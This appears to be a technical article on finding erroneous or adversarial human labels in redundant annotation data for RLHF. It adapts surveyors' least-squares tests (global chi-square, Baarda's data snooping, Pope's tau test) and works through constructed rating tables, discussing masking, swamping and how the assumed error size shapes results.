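# Detecting corrupted or adversarial labels among redundant human annotations

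## What several labels on one item can reveal

Much of machine learning depends on people's answers to small questions, such as whether a comment is offensive, how relevant a document is to a search, or which of two chatbot replies is better. The person who answers is a rater, and the answer is a label. Raters make mistakes, misunderstand the task and sometimes cheat. When several of them label the same item, an analyst can compare their labels and estimate which ones are probably wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as measurement, with each label being the item's true value plus some error. Comparing labels is then much like comparing a surveyor's repeated measurements of the same distance.

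Wrong labels are especially harmful in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots that Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preference labels, for which raters compare replies to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model to score replies the way the raters judged them. Finally, they optimise the language model so that its replies earn high scores. Any error the reward model has learned from the labels therefore affects which replies the language model is trained to give. Lambert warns that subtle biases in preference data pass easily to the finished model, and a rater could deliberately change the model's behaviour in the same way. Developers usually have no answer key to check the labels against, because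 the preferred reply only has to be better than the alternative, not correct.

### The table of raters and items

Labels come in three formats. A category label assigns the item to a class, such as true, false or unverifiable. A rating places the item on a scale, often from 1 to 5. A pairwise preference records which of two responses the rater thinks is better, and sometimes how strongly. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an Nvidia dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, raters chose among six values from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Developers often discard the strength. Lambert, for example, describes early RLHF work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model.

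The label format limits what a check can find. If one annotator rates an item 1 and several others rate it 4, a check can compute how far the wrong rating is from the rest. A wrong category is only a mismatch unless the categories are ordered, and a wrong binary preference is always a flip.

In the constructed example below, seven raters score six replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). An analyst would see everything except the last column.

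| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | F | How the rater worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Carefully |
| R2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Carefully |
| R3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Carefully, with one slip on F |
| R4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Carefully, but one point too generous |
| R5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Read the scale backwards |
| R6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Pressed the same key throughout |
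| R7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Clicked at random |

If only R3 had scored reply F, the label would be 1, and nothing would show that R3 meant 4. Adding R1's label of 4 reveals an error but not which label is wrong. With R2's 4 as well, the 1 becomes the more likely error. The surveying tutorial *Redundancy* describes the same sequence with a tape measure. A second measurement of a distance came out about 100 feet shorter than the first, and a third agreed with the first, which pointed to a miscounted tape length in the second.

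The redundancy, written f, is the number of labels minus the number of quantities estimated from them. With one unknown value per item, one label gives f = 0, two give f = 1 and three give f = 2. Estimating anything else, such as how generous each rater is, reduces f further.

Three labels can suggest which one is wrong only if raters err independently and are right more often than not. This is easy to forget with binary preferences, because three of them always produce a majority. If three raters choose at random, they will split two to one three-quarters of the time, and the minority label will be no more likely to be wrong than either of the others.

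Much preference data lacks even this much redundancy. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the major public preference datasets either have a single rater per item or merge the labels into one before release. *ResponseRank* (2025) took a dataset with four labels per comparison and kept one at random to imitate typical RLHF data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five labels per comparison. They kept the three that agreed most, dropped the comparison if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. They report high agreement among their raters and attribute this partly to the filtering.

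### Where bad labels come from

Chew and colleagues divide the error in a label into parts due to the item, the rater's stable habits and the moment of labeling. In a table with one column per item and one row per rater, these correspond roughly to a column, a row and a single cell.

A slip is a wrong entry by a rater who knew the correct answer, and it leaves one odd cell in an otherwise sound row, like R3's score for F. xyHt's *Methods of Analyzing Data, Part 1* describes a survey crew whose note-keeper heard the radio call sign "107" while recording an angle and wrote down 107. The crew noticed the mistake only when they fitted all the measurements together, and the field notes then explained it. A slip that large is easy to find, but when a rater hits 4 instead of 5, the error looks like ordinary scatter.

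Inattention and fatigue also cause labels to disagree. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classes this disagreement as random, as opposed to a rater's settled view. The errors may cluster late in a session, but the analyst can see this only if the data include the order in which the labels were made.

Misread instructions affect a whole row, or the part of it where the misread rule applies. R5's scores are a mirror image of R1's, so they are informative once someone notices the reversal, but they do not show why the rater reversed the scale. *GPM* (2020), a statistical model of rater behaviour, puts raters who misunderstood the task in the same class as raters who invert their labels on purpose, and the labels alone are probably not enough to separate them.

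Rater bias, a constant tendency to score high or low, shifts the row, sometimes by a large amount. In the expert ratings of aesthetic quality behind *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the raters' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. An analyst can estimate a constant shift and subtract it, except where a score reaches the end of the scale, as R4's does on reply C. But the same raters also differed in how often they used the extreme scores 1 and 5, from 10% of the time to 81%. This difference stretches the scale, so subtracting a constant does not correct it. Pairwise comparison reduced the differences between raters, but the share of comparisons that a rater awarded to response A still ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%.

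Some raters do not do the task. In *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff paid 33 online workers to rate documents' relevance to search queries on a five-point scale, and compared each label with the majority's. They classed 55% of the workers as proper raters, who matched the majority 75% of the time. Another 21% seemed to click at random and matched it 20% of the time, the rate expected from blind guessing among five options. A further 9% apparently guessed on most items but answered some properly, 9% mostly repeated the same label, and 6% were honest but imprecise. These shares are rough, because 9% of 33 workers is only three people and the majority included the guessers' own votes.

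The errors each type of rater leaves are more useful than the proportion of raters of each type. Honest raters in that experiment erred by about one step on the scale, while random clickers were often far from the right answer. A rater who repeats a single label, like R6, is harder to catch by distance when that label is in the middle of the scale, because no right answer is far from it. Two such raters who choose the same label will also seem to confirm each other.

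A guess at a binary label is right half the time on a balanced set, so there may be better evidence of guessing than the labels themselves. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), researchers asked crowd workers to explain each label in writing and reviewed every submission by hand. They rejected 49.2% of the submissions, some for obvious copying and pasting and others for lacking a meaningful explanation. Workers spent an average of 2 minutes 20 seconds on each submission, and 3 minutes on those that were approved.

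Researchers call raters like these spammers, but they disagree about who counts as one. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) contrasts a definition that requires intent with one that requires only random labels, and notes that genuine raters also fail attention checks for innocent reasons. A table of labels holds no evidence of intent, so the workable definition of a spammer is a rater whose labels carry no information about the item.

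An adversarial rater has information about the correct label and uses it to shift the result. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) distinguishes adversaries, who intentionally give wrong answers, from spammers, who make no effort. An adversary who inverts every label looks like R5. A more careful adversary labels nearly every item honestly and gives false labels only on the few they want to affect. Each false label will look like a mistake, or will not stand out at all if it falls within the normal scatter.

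Whether raters coordinate affects what their labels reveal more than how skilled they are. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated colluding raters who all gave the same randomly chosen label on each item, and added more of them until half of all labels were malicious. Comparing labels across many items can expose colluders like these, because they agree with one another too often, especially on answers that everyone else rejects. The labels on a single item can be misleading, because if two of its three raters are colluding, the honest rater is the outlier.

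The same thing can happen without bad intent when all raters share an error. A second surveying tutorial, *Network Adjustment*, describes a crew that enters the wrong atmospheric conditions into its instrument, so every distance is off by the same proportion. The measurements still fit together, so no adjustment finds the fault. Labels would have the same problem if all raters followed badly written guidelines in the same wrong way, or if they all favored longer replies. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases in preference data. Detecting a shared error requires outside information, such as items with known answers, because comparing raters with each other won't reveal it.

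### Disagreement that is not error

Careful raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, two raters who weigh accuracy, brevity and warmth differently will prefer different chatbot replies. Researchers call this human label variation, and it is what analysts are most likely to mistake for a bad label. Xu and colleagues reserve the word "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface.

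Chew and colleagues give the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous." Two raters disagree about whether it is offensive, and each would give the same label again. To allow for this, they add a term to their model for a rater's stable reading of a particular item, separate from the error terms. In the table, however, these stable differences look like several of the faults above. A rater with an unusual but consistent standard produces a shifted row, much like R4's, and a single unpopular judgement produces an odd cell, much like R3's. An ambiguous item tends to scatter the labels in its whole column. One of their examples is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage.

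Showing the rater the item again helps distinguish mistakes from genuine disagreement, because raters will usually correct a slip but won't change a label they meant. Few datasets include this check. The risk of confusing the two is not small, since in one analysis that Xu and colleagues cite, pure error accounts for only a minority of the disagreements in two well-known preference datasets.

### False alarms and missed detections

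A rule for flagging labels can flag a sound label, which is a false alarm, or pass a bad one, which is a missed detection. The significance level is the false-alarm rate the analyst accepts in advance, or the probability that the test flags a sound label. At a level of 1%, the test will flag about 100 of 10,000 sound labels. Power is the probability that the test catches a real error, so the missed-detection rate is one minus the power. Power depends on the size of the error, because large errors are easier to catch than small ones.

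Gold items are questions with known answers that a project mixes in with the real ones to check its raters. Vuurens and colleagues point out that they reject some proper raters who were unlucky and let some spammers through. For a rough calculation based on their accuracy figures, suppose a proper rater gets each gold item right with probability 0.75, a random clicker with 0.20 and a part-time guesser with 0.52, independently from item to item.

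| Reject a rater who gets | Proper raters rejected | Random clickers caught | Part-time guessers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer of 5 right | 10.4% | 94.2% | 46.3% |
| 1 or fewer of 5 right | 1.6% | 73.7% | 16.3% |
| 5 or fewer of 10 right | 7.8% | 99.4% | 57.3% |

With five gold items, a rule that keeps more of the proper raters also lets more guessers through. Ten items with the cut-off at half right do better than the first rule in every column, but the project needs twice as many questions whose answers it already knows. The figures for guessers are probably optimistic, because Vuurens and colleagues point out that spammers know about gold items and may answer properly whenever a question looks like one.

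### Surveyors and statisticians

The methods for checking labels against each other come from two traditions that developed largely separately. In one, surveyors take more measurements than they need and fit them together by least squares, which finds the values that minimize the sum of squared discrepancies. They then look for measurements that fit badly. According to a GNU manual on adjusting survey networks, blunders can be removed only when there are surplus measurements, and removing suspicious measurements may leave others with nothing to check them. This tradition is unusually good at calculating how large an error could go undetected in a given set of measurements.

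In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of individual observers when the truth is unknown. Vuurens and colleagues describe its original case, in which five anaesthetists each assessed 45 patients on a four-point scale. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as a majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each observer confuses one grade with another. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable observers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Unlike least squares, which needs numbers, the method works directly on categories.

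Work on crowdsourced labels often uses models descended from Dawid and Skene's but rarely uses the surveyors' tests. No published study appears to have applied those tests together to human preference data. Doing so would extend them from instruments to people, whose errors may be less independent and less stable than the tests assume.

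## Testing whether the labels are consistent as a whole

Before looking for a bad measurement, surveyors check whether the measurements as a whole are as consistent as they should be. This requires a model of how the measurements depend on the unknown quantities and an estimate of how large ordinary errors are. The same check works for ratings, but ordinary error is much harder to estimate for people than for instruments.

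### The model and its fit

Surveyors write the model as y = Ax + ε, where y lists the n measurements, x the unknown quantities and ε the errors. A is a table of known coefficients, with one row per measurement, that links each measurement to the unknowns. *Adjustment Computations* (Snow, 2025) calls this the Gauss-Markov model and pairs it with a covariance matrix, here called Q, which describes how large the errors tend to be and how they are correlated. In the simplest case, the errors are uncorrelated and all have the same standard deviation, σ.

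For ratings, the simplest useful version is

label = item quality + rater bias + error.

*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for viewers' scores of video quality, but with a separate σ for each viewer. In the matrix A, the row for rater D's label on item 3 has 1s in the columns for item 3 and rater D, and zeros elsewhere.

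The labels cannot determine the overall level of quality, because adding one point to every item's quality and subtracting one from every rater's bias leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Li and colleagues resolve this by requiring the biases to sum to zero. They point out that bias is relative, so generosity shared equally by all raters does not show up as bias.

In matrix form, the least-squares estimate of the qualities and biases is x̂ = (AᵀQ⁻¹A)⁻¹AᵀQ⁻¹y. If every rater has labelled every item and σ is the same throughout, this reduces to averages. An item's estimated quality is the mean of its labels, and a rater's estimated bias is the rater's mean minus the grand mean. Subtracting both from the label gives

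residual = label − rater mean − item mean + grand mean.

Part of this is already routine in video rating. Li and colleagues describe a telecommunications standard, ITU-T P.913, that subtracts each clip's mean score, averages what is left for each viewer, and removes that average as the viewer's bias. When every rater has scored every item, this gives the same residuals as least squares. When some scores are missing, the analyst needs the matrix solution. The simple averages can then mislead, because a rater who happened to receive the better items will look generous.

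With I raters and J items, there are IJ labels. The fit estimates I + J quantities, less one because the biases must sum to zero. The redundancy is therefore f = IJ − (I + J − 1), which simplifies to (I − 1)(J − 1).

### A worked example

In this constructed example, four raters score five items from 1 to 5.

| Rater | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
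| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.60 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.20 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.20 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.20 |
| Mean | 1.75 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 1.50 | 2.55 |

Rater B's mean is 0.65 above the grand mean, so B's estimated bias is +0.65. For B's label on item 3, the fit predicts 3.50 + 0.65 = 4.15. The label is 5, which leaves a residual of 0.85. The same calculation for every cell gives these residuals:

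| Rater | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.55 | 0.675 |
| B | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.40 | −0.15 | 1.075 |
| C | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | −0.40 | −0.15 | 1.075 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 6.075 |

The squared residuals add up to 8.9. Whether that is too much depends on σ. Suppose the analyst has good reason to expect ordinary errors with a standard deviation of half a point, so σ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25. The test statistic is the sum of squares divided by σ²:

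T = 8.9 / 0.25 = 35.6.

The comparison value comes from the chi-square distribution, which Snow credits to the German geodesist F. R. Helmert in 1876. Dividing a normally distributed error by σ gives a standard normal variable, and the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. The analyst has residuals instead of the true errors, and residuals are less free to vary. In the table above, every row and every column of residuals sums to zero, so the residuals of raters A, B and C on items 1 to 4 determine the other eight. Only 12 of the 20 residuals can therefore vary freely, and T follows a chi-square distribution with f = 3 × 4 = 12 degrees of freedom. In general, T = eᵀQ⁻¹e, where e is the list of residuals, and the degrees of freedom are n minus the number of independent unknowns.

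A chi-square variable with 12 degrees of freedom averages 12 and exceeds 21.03 only 5% of the time. The set's value of 35.6 clearly fails the test. If the model and σ were both right, a value this high would occur in about four tables out of 10,000.

Snow suggests checking that roughly half the residuals are negative once the redundancy is above 10 or 20. Here 9 of the 20 are negative, so this check would not have revealed the problem.

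### Three explanations for a rejection

Kavouras (1982), in *On the Detection of Outliers and the Determination of Reliability*, lists three possible causes of a failed test: blunders in the observations, wrong weights, or a wrong mathematical model. For ratings, these correspond to bad labels, a σ that is too small, or a model that omits a real characteristic of the raters or items.

In the example, D's score of 1 for item 3 is the obvious suspect because the others rated the item 4 or 5, although confirming this takes a test on individual labels. But if ordinary errors on this task are closer to a full point than to half a point, nothing in the table is unusual.

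The additive model may also be wrong, since it has no term for raters who stretch or compress the scale. If one rater scores three items 1, 3 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, they agree on the order and the average, but each has a residual of half a point on the first and last items. Over enough items, these residuals alone would push the statistic past its limit, even if no rater made a mistake.

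The size of the error may vary too. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) models video ratings with one variance for each viewer and another for each piece of content, because some content is harder to judge. If a set contains many ambiguous items, a σ that suits the clear ones will be too small for the rest. The general form of the test can give each label its own variance in Q, but the analyst has to know those variances.

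The global test cannot distinguish between the explanations because its alternative hypothesis doesn't specify a particular fault. *A half-century of Baarda's concept of reliability* (Rofatto, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2018) describes both hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the model holds with a known covariance matrix. The alternative adds as many unknown errors as there are redundant observations, which is enough to explain any pattern of residuals. A high statistic is therefore evidence against the model and σ taken together, but it doesn't show what should replace them.

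Sometimes even a more specific test could not distinguish a slip from an honest preference. Suppose item 3 is a long, thorough reply and D prefers short ones. The analyst could add a term to the model for D's personal view of item 3. That term would absorb D's label completely, so the model would fit the remaining 19 labels exactly as if the analyst had deleted D's label as a slip. The two explanations have different consequences for the dataset, but they fit the labels equally well. To tell them apart, the analyst would need other evidence, such as D's answer when shown the item again or D's scores on other long replies.

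TU Delft's *6.2 Summary*, from a university course on estimation, gives no single procedure for this step and leaves much to experience and prior knowledge of which errors are likely. After any correction, the analyst should run the test again. A pass shows that the correction was sufficient, but a different one might also have worked. In the example, either deleting D's label or raising σ to 0.9 brings the statistic under the limit.

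### How the result depends on σ

Since σ enters the statistic as a square, modest changes in it can reverse the result.

| Assumed σ | Statistic | Result against 21.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55.6 | Rejected |
| 0.5 | 35.6 | Rejected |
| 0.6 | 24.7 | Rejected |
| 0.7 | 18.2 | Passes |
| 0.9 | 11.0 | Passes |

The result changes at σ ≈ 0.65. Few teams could say in advance whether their raters' ordinary error is 0.6 or 0.7 of a point, and a team that sets σ after seeing the residuals can get whichever result it wants.

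A very large σ would make the statistic suspiciously small. Snow gives a two-sided version of the test to detect this, with limits of 4.40 and 23.34 in the example at the 5% level. A result below the lower limit means the labels agree more closely than the assumed error allows. This usually happens because σ is too large, but human raters could also have copied labels.

The value of σ must not come from the table being tested. Estimating it from this table gives the square root of 8.9/12, or 0.86. But dividing a table's sum of squares by its own estimate of σ² always gives a statistic of exactly f, here 12, so every table would pass, however bad its labels. This is why Kavouras says the test has no meaning unless the analyst knows the error variance beforehand. The TU Delft course allows rescaling σ in this way only when the analyst is sure of the model and has good reason to rule out outliers,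 which someone checking for bad labels can't assume.

### Estimating σ from repeated ratings

A better source is the same rater scoring the same item twice. The item's quality and the rater's bias are the same both times, so they cancel in the difference, which contains only the two errors. If these are independent, the difference has variance 2σ². With m repeated pairs and differences d, the estimate is

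σ² = (sum of d²) / 2m.

Collecting repeats takes little extra work. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a study of speech translation for Nigerian languages, included five repeated items in each of its rating surveys. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight raters scored how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. Each rater saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses swapped and at least 12 other items in between to make them less likely to remember their first score. Of the 24 repeated scores for overall similarity, 16 matched the first score and 8 differed from it by one point. The formula gives σ² = 8/48, so σ is about 0.41. The same calculation gives 0.35 for similarity of form and 0.32 for similarity of meaning.

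Twenty-four repeats do not determine σ very precisely. If the errors are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 runs from about 0.32 to 0.57. Snow's treatment of two estimated variances can account for this uncertainty. Suppose the raters in the worked example had also given 24 repeats, which yielded an estimate of σ² = 0.25. The analyst would divide the table's own variance estimate, 8.9/12 = 0.742, by 0.25 to get 2.97, and compare this ratio with an F distribution with 12 and 24 degrees of freedom. The table still fails at the 5% level, but the limit is 2.18, higher than the 21.03/12 = 1.75 that would apply if σ were known exactly.

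A bigger problem with repeats is that they measure only how much raters disagree with themselves. In the similarity study, no rater moved by more than one point on a repeat, but two different raters were at least two points apart on overall similarity in 21.9% of comparisons. Even if all the other comparisons had been exact matches, the same formula applied to those gaps would give a σ of at least 0.66. Part of the extra disagreement between raters is rater bias, which the additive model removes. The rest probably includes stable differences in how people read particular items, which neither the model nor a σ estimated from repeats accounts for.

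The choice of σ therefore determines what the test counts as a fault. If σ is estimated from repeats, honest disagreement can cause a rejection. To tolerate such disagreement, an analyst could instead estimate σ from the residuals of an earlier batch that the team has checked by hand. This larger σ will also hide more real mistakes, but it is more sensible for labels meant to preserve differences of opinion.

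We also cannot assume that a rater's own error is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot responses, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% of those where their first preference had been only slight. Some participants may have really changed their minds, and repeating the comparison cannot distinguish that from error.

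### What a pass does not prove

Kavouras prefers to call a hypothesis "not rejected" rather than "accepted", because a pass means only that there was too little reason in the data to doubt it. At σ = 0.9, the worked example passes with D's 1 still included.

Small errors are especially likely to go undetected. If σ really is 0.5 and one label in a table of this size is wrong by one point, the statistic's average rises only from 12 to 14.4. The test would reject such a table about one time in eight.

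Larger errors can go undetected in large tables, because ordinary scatter in the other labels dilutes the effect of one bad label. With four raters and 100 items, f is 297 and the 5% limit is about 338. A three-point error in one of the 400 labels would raise the expected statistic to about 324, so the set would usually pass. Testing smaller batches makes one bad label easier to detect but produces more false alarms overall, because each batch has its own 5% chance of one.

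Like any comparison among raters, the test cannot detect an error they all share. If all four had scored item 3 one point lower, every residual would have stayed the same. Raters who coordinate their labels can exploit this.

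## Finding which label is wrong

The global test rejected the table of four raters and five items but did not identify which label was wrong. In 1968, the Dutch geodesist Willem Baarda published a test for single measurements, and surveyors call its use data snooping. The test calculates, for each measurement in turn, how much better the model would fit if that measurement alone had an unknown error.

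### The test for one label

Suppose label k is off by an amount ∇ and every other label contains only ordinary error. The model becomes

y = Ax + c∇ + ε,

where c is a column of zeros with a single 1 in position k. The null hypothesis is that ∇ = 0. Kok (1984), in *On Data Snooping and Multiple Outlier Testing*, derives the test by comparing the sum of squared residuals with and without the extra term.

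The analyst doesn't have to refit the model for every label. Least squares turns errors into residuals through a fixed matrix R, so that e = Rε. For independent errors of equal variance, R = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The k-th diagonal element of R is the redundancy number r_k, the share of an error in label k that shows up in that label's own residual. A shift of ∇ therefore changes the residual by r_k∇, and the estimate of the shift is

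∇̂ = e_k / r_k.

Multiplying R by itself gives R again, which makes the variance of e_k equal to σ²r_k. Dividing the residual by its standard deviation gives Baarda's statistic:

w = e_k / (σ√r_k).

If no label is wrong and the errors are normal, w follows a standard normal distribution.

When every rater has labelled every item, all labels have the same redundancy number, f/n, which is 12/20 = 0.6 in the worked example. D's label on item 3 has a residual of −2.15, so with σ = 0.5

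w = −2.15 / (0.5 × √0.6) = −5.55.

The estimated error is −2.15/0.6 = −3.58 points. Judging by the rest of the table, D should have given about 4.6 instead of 1. The next largest |w| is 2.19, for B's and C's labels on item 3 and D's label on item 5.

Those three labels stand out mainly because of D's error. In this table, an error in one label changes the residuals of the other labels on the same item by −0.2 times the error each, those of the rater's other labels by −0.15 times, and all remaining residuals by 0.05 times. D's error of −3.58 therefore adds 0.72 to each of the other residuals on item 3 and 0.54 to each of D's other residuals.

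Removing the label lowers the global statistic by w². Here 5.55² is 30.8, so the statistic drops from 35.6 to 4.8. This is well below the 5% limit of 19.68 for 11 degrees of freedom, so the remaining 19 labels pass.

The test cannot identify which label is wrong when an item has only one or two raters. If only one rater labelled an item, that label has r_k = 0 and its residual is always zero. If two raters did, their labels have equal and opposite residuals and therefore the same |w|, so Kok recommends listing both as suspects.

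### Testing many labels at once

The 5% limit on |w| is 1.96 for a single label chosen in advance. An analyst who picks the largest |w| among all 20 labels has 20 chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, a table with no bad labels would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. In the example, a limit of 1.96 would flag the three labels with a |w| of 2.19 as well as D's.

The usual remedy is to divide the overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which *Multiple Outlier Detection* (Lehmann and Lösler, 2016) calls the Bonferroni equation. For 20 labels and an overall rate of 5%, each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.05/20 = 0.25%, and the limit rises to about 3.02. Only D's label exceeds it. The true overall rate can't exceed 5%, and it is somewhat lower because the residuals are correlated.

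The limit has to grow with the number of labels, from 3.84 for 400 labels to 4.57 for 10,000. Surveyors often use 3.29 regardless of size, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of 0.1% per measurement and would produce about ten false alarms on 10,000 sound labels.

Even with the higher limit, the local test can find an error that the global test misses, so passing the global test is a poor reason to skip the local one. In the earlier case of four raters and 100 items, one three-point error among 400 labels usually left the global statistic below its limit. That label's w would average 5.2, so the local test would detect it about nine times in ten. *Performance Comparison of Least Squares, Iterative and Global L1 Norm Minimization* (Baselga, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives a surveying example with 20 measured height differences, one of them wrong by 35 mm. The set passed the global test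 at the 0.1% level, but in the local test |w| exceeded 3.29 for three measurements and was largest for the wrong one.

### When σ is unknown

The w-test needs a value of σ from outside the table. Pope (1976), in *The Statistics of Residuals and The Detection of Outliers*, observes that real surveys often contradict the value assumed beforehand, and describes a test that estimates σ from the same residuals:

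τ = e_k / (σ̂√r_k).

Unlike the global test, the local test still works with such an estimate, because it compares one residual with the others. In the example, σ̂ is 0.861, which gives D's label τ = −3.22. Its magnitude exceeds the 5% limit of about 2.63 for 20 labels and f = 12, so the label still fails.

Pope's limits come from the tau distribution, which W. R. Thompson published in 1935. Its values cannot exceed √f, however large the error is. Squaring τ shows why:

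τ² = f × (e_k²/r_k) / (sum of squared residuals).

Removing label k would reduce the sum of squares by e_k²/r_k. This reduction can't be more than the whole sum, so τ² can't be more than f. In the example, τ can be at most √12 = 3.46. D's label comes close to this limit because it accounts for 7.70 of the 8.9 sum of squares, or 87%.

With little redundancy, this ceiling makes the test almost useless. Suppose an analyst tests the three labels on one item, using only those labels to estimate σ. Then f = 2 and the ceiling is 1.414, just above Pope's limit of 1.412 at the 10% level. The labels 4, 4 and 3 fail because removing the 3 leaves two identical labels, which puts its |τ| at the ceiling. The labels 5, 4 and 1 pass, with a largest |τ| of 1.37, despite disagreeing far more. Estimating σ from many items together avoids this problem.

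Another version estimates σ after leaving out the suspect label. In the example, σ̂ falls to 0.33 and the statistic becomes −8.42, which the analyst compares with Student's t distribution with f − 1 = 11 degrees of freedom. This looks like much stronger evidence, but the two versions always reach the same verdict at the same false-alarm rate, since

t = τ√(f − 1) / √(f − τ²).

Lehmann and Lösler use the t version because the tau distribution is more cumbersome.

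### Removing labels one at a time

Each of these tests assumes that at most one label is wrong. To look for more, surveyors repeat the test in a procedure called iterative data snooping:

1. Fit the model and compute w for every label.
2. If the largest |w| exceeds the limit, remove that label and no other.
3. Refit the model to the remaining labels, and recompute their residuals and redundancy numbers.
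4. Repeat until no |w| exceeds the limit.

In the example, the first round removes D's label on item 3. After the refit, the |w| of B's and C's labels on that item falls from 2.19 to 0.37. The largest |w| in the table is then 1.17, for D's label on item 2, so the procedure stops. Removing every label above a limit of 1.96 in the first round would have discarded three sound labels.

Each removal uses up one unit of redundancy, so the procedure can remove at most f labels.

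Lehmann and Lösler object to the procedure's logic. Each round identifies a label on the assumption that it is the only wrong one, but the next round drops that assumption and keeps the result. The procedure can also remove a sound label instead of the wrong one, or keep removing sound labels after it has found the error. Rofatto, Matsuoka and Klein (2017), in *An Attempt to Analyse Baarda's Iterative Data Snooping Procedure*, simulated both mistakes in a satellite-positioning network by adding one error at a time. Of the false-alarm rates they tried, 0.1% per test was generally the best for avoiding wrong exclusions. The procedure had a high success rate in locating errors of about 4.5σ. An error of that size would be 2.25 points on the example's rating scale, though the 4.5σ figure depends on the layout of the network.

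Kok and Pope warn against deleting measurements automatically. Kok treats the output as a list of suspects for someone to investigate. He also suggests adding a second pass, which he had not yet tested. The first pass would use a loose limit, 5% or 10% per test, to remove anything doubtful. The second would put the suspects back one at a time and test each at 0.1%, while the other suspects stayed out.

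### Masking and swamping

Several bad labels can distort the fit so much that some of them no longer stand out, which is called masking. They can also make good labels look bad, which is called swamping.

Both occur in the worked example if C also slips on item 3 and enters 1 instead of 4, which makes the item's scores 4, 5, 1 and 1.

| Label on item 3 | Score | w, all labels included | w after removing D's label |
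|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.71 | 1.46 |
| B | 5 | 3.74 | 2.56 |
| C | 1 | −2.45 | −4.02 |
| D | 1 | −4.00 | removed |

In the first round, B's sound label is over the limit of 3.02 and C's wrong one is under it. Iterative removal takes out D's label, then C's, and stops. Those are the two wrong labels, but the margin is small. Removing them brings the global statistic down to 4.65, while removing A's and B's instead would bring it down to 5.15. Both values are far below the limit of 18.31, so the table gives almost no reason to conclude that C and D are wrong rather than A and B.

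If σ is unknown, the procedure fails at the first step on the same table. The second error raises the estimate of σ, so D's label has a τ of only −2.28 and no label reaches the limit of 2.63.

Different combinations of errors can leave identical residuals. If two of an item's four raters score it three points too low, the residuals are the same as if the other two had scored it three points too high, because the model adjusts its estimate of the item's quality to fit the scores. Residuals alone can't distinguish these cases. Choosing between such combinations requires a further assumption, for example that a few errors are more likely than many. Raters who coordinate their labels can make that assumption false.

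Kok's simulations show how severe both effects can be. He planted eight errors in a network of 70 measurements, and the largest was about 500 times the size of an ordinary error. In the first round, 54 measurements had a |w| above the limit of 3.29, and 48 of them were sound. Two of the planted errors fell below the limit, including one of about 99σ with a |w| of 1.90. Iterative removal still found all eight errors and flagged no sound measurements.

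In a second network, with fewer checks on each measurement, the procedure found all six planted errors. When Kok added two more, it found six of the eight and also flagged a correct distance measurement. That measurement shared a survey station with one of the two missed errors. The procedure assigned it an error of 3.2 m, while the missed error was 1 m.

*A Robust Method for Multiple Outliers Detection in Multi-Parametric Models* (Chong, 1987) gives five examples from photogrammetry (measurement from photographs) in which the tests found nothing.

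| Measurements | Large errors among them | Largest standardised residual | Tau limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 | 1.88 | 2.91 |
| 26 | 11 | 1.88 | 2.84 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.61 | 2.69 |
| 16 | 5 | 1.86 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.95 |

None of the residuals reached 1.96, the limit for a single w-test. Chong divided each residual by an estimated standard deviation, which the errors had inflated. With a σ fixed in advance, errors that large would almost certainly have pushed some residuals over the limit, though perhaps not those of the faulty observations. The last example is the most relevant to ratings, since two bad labels in ten is not unusual.

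### Other ways to search

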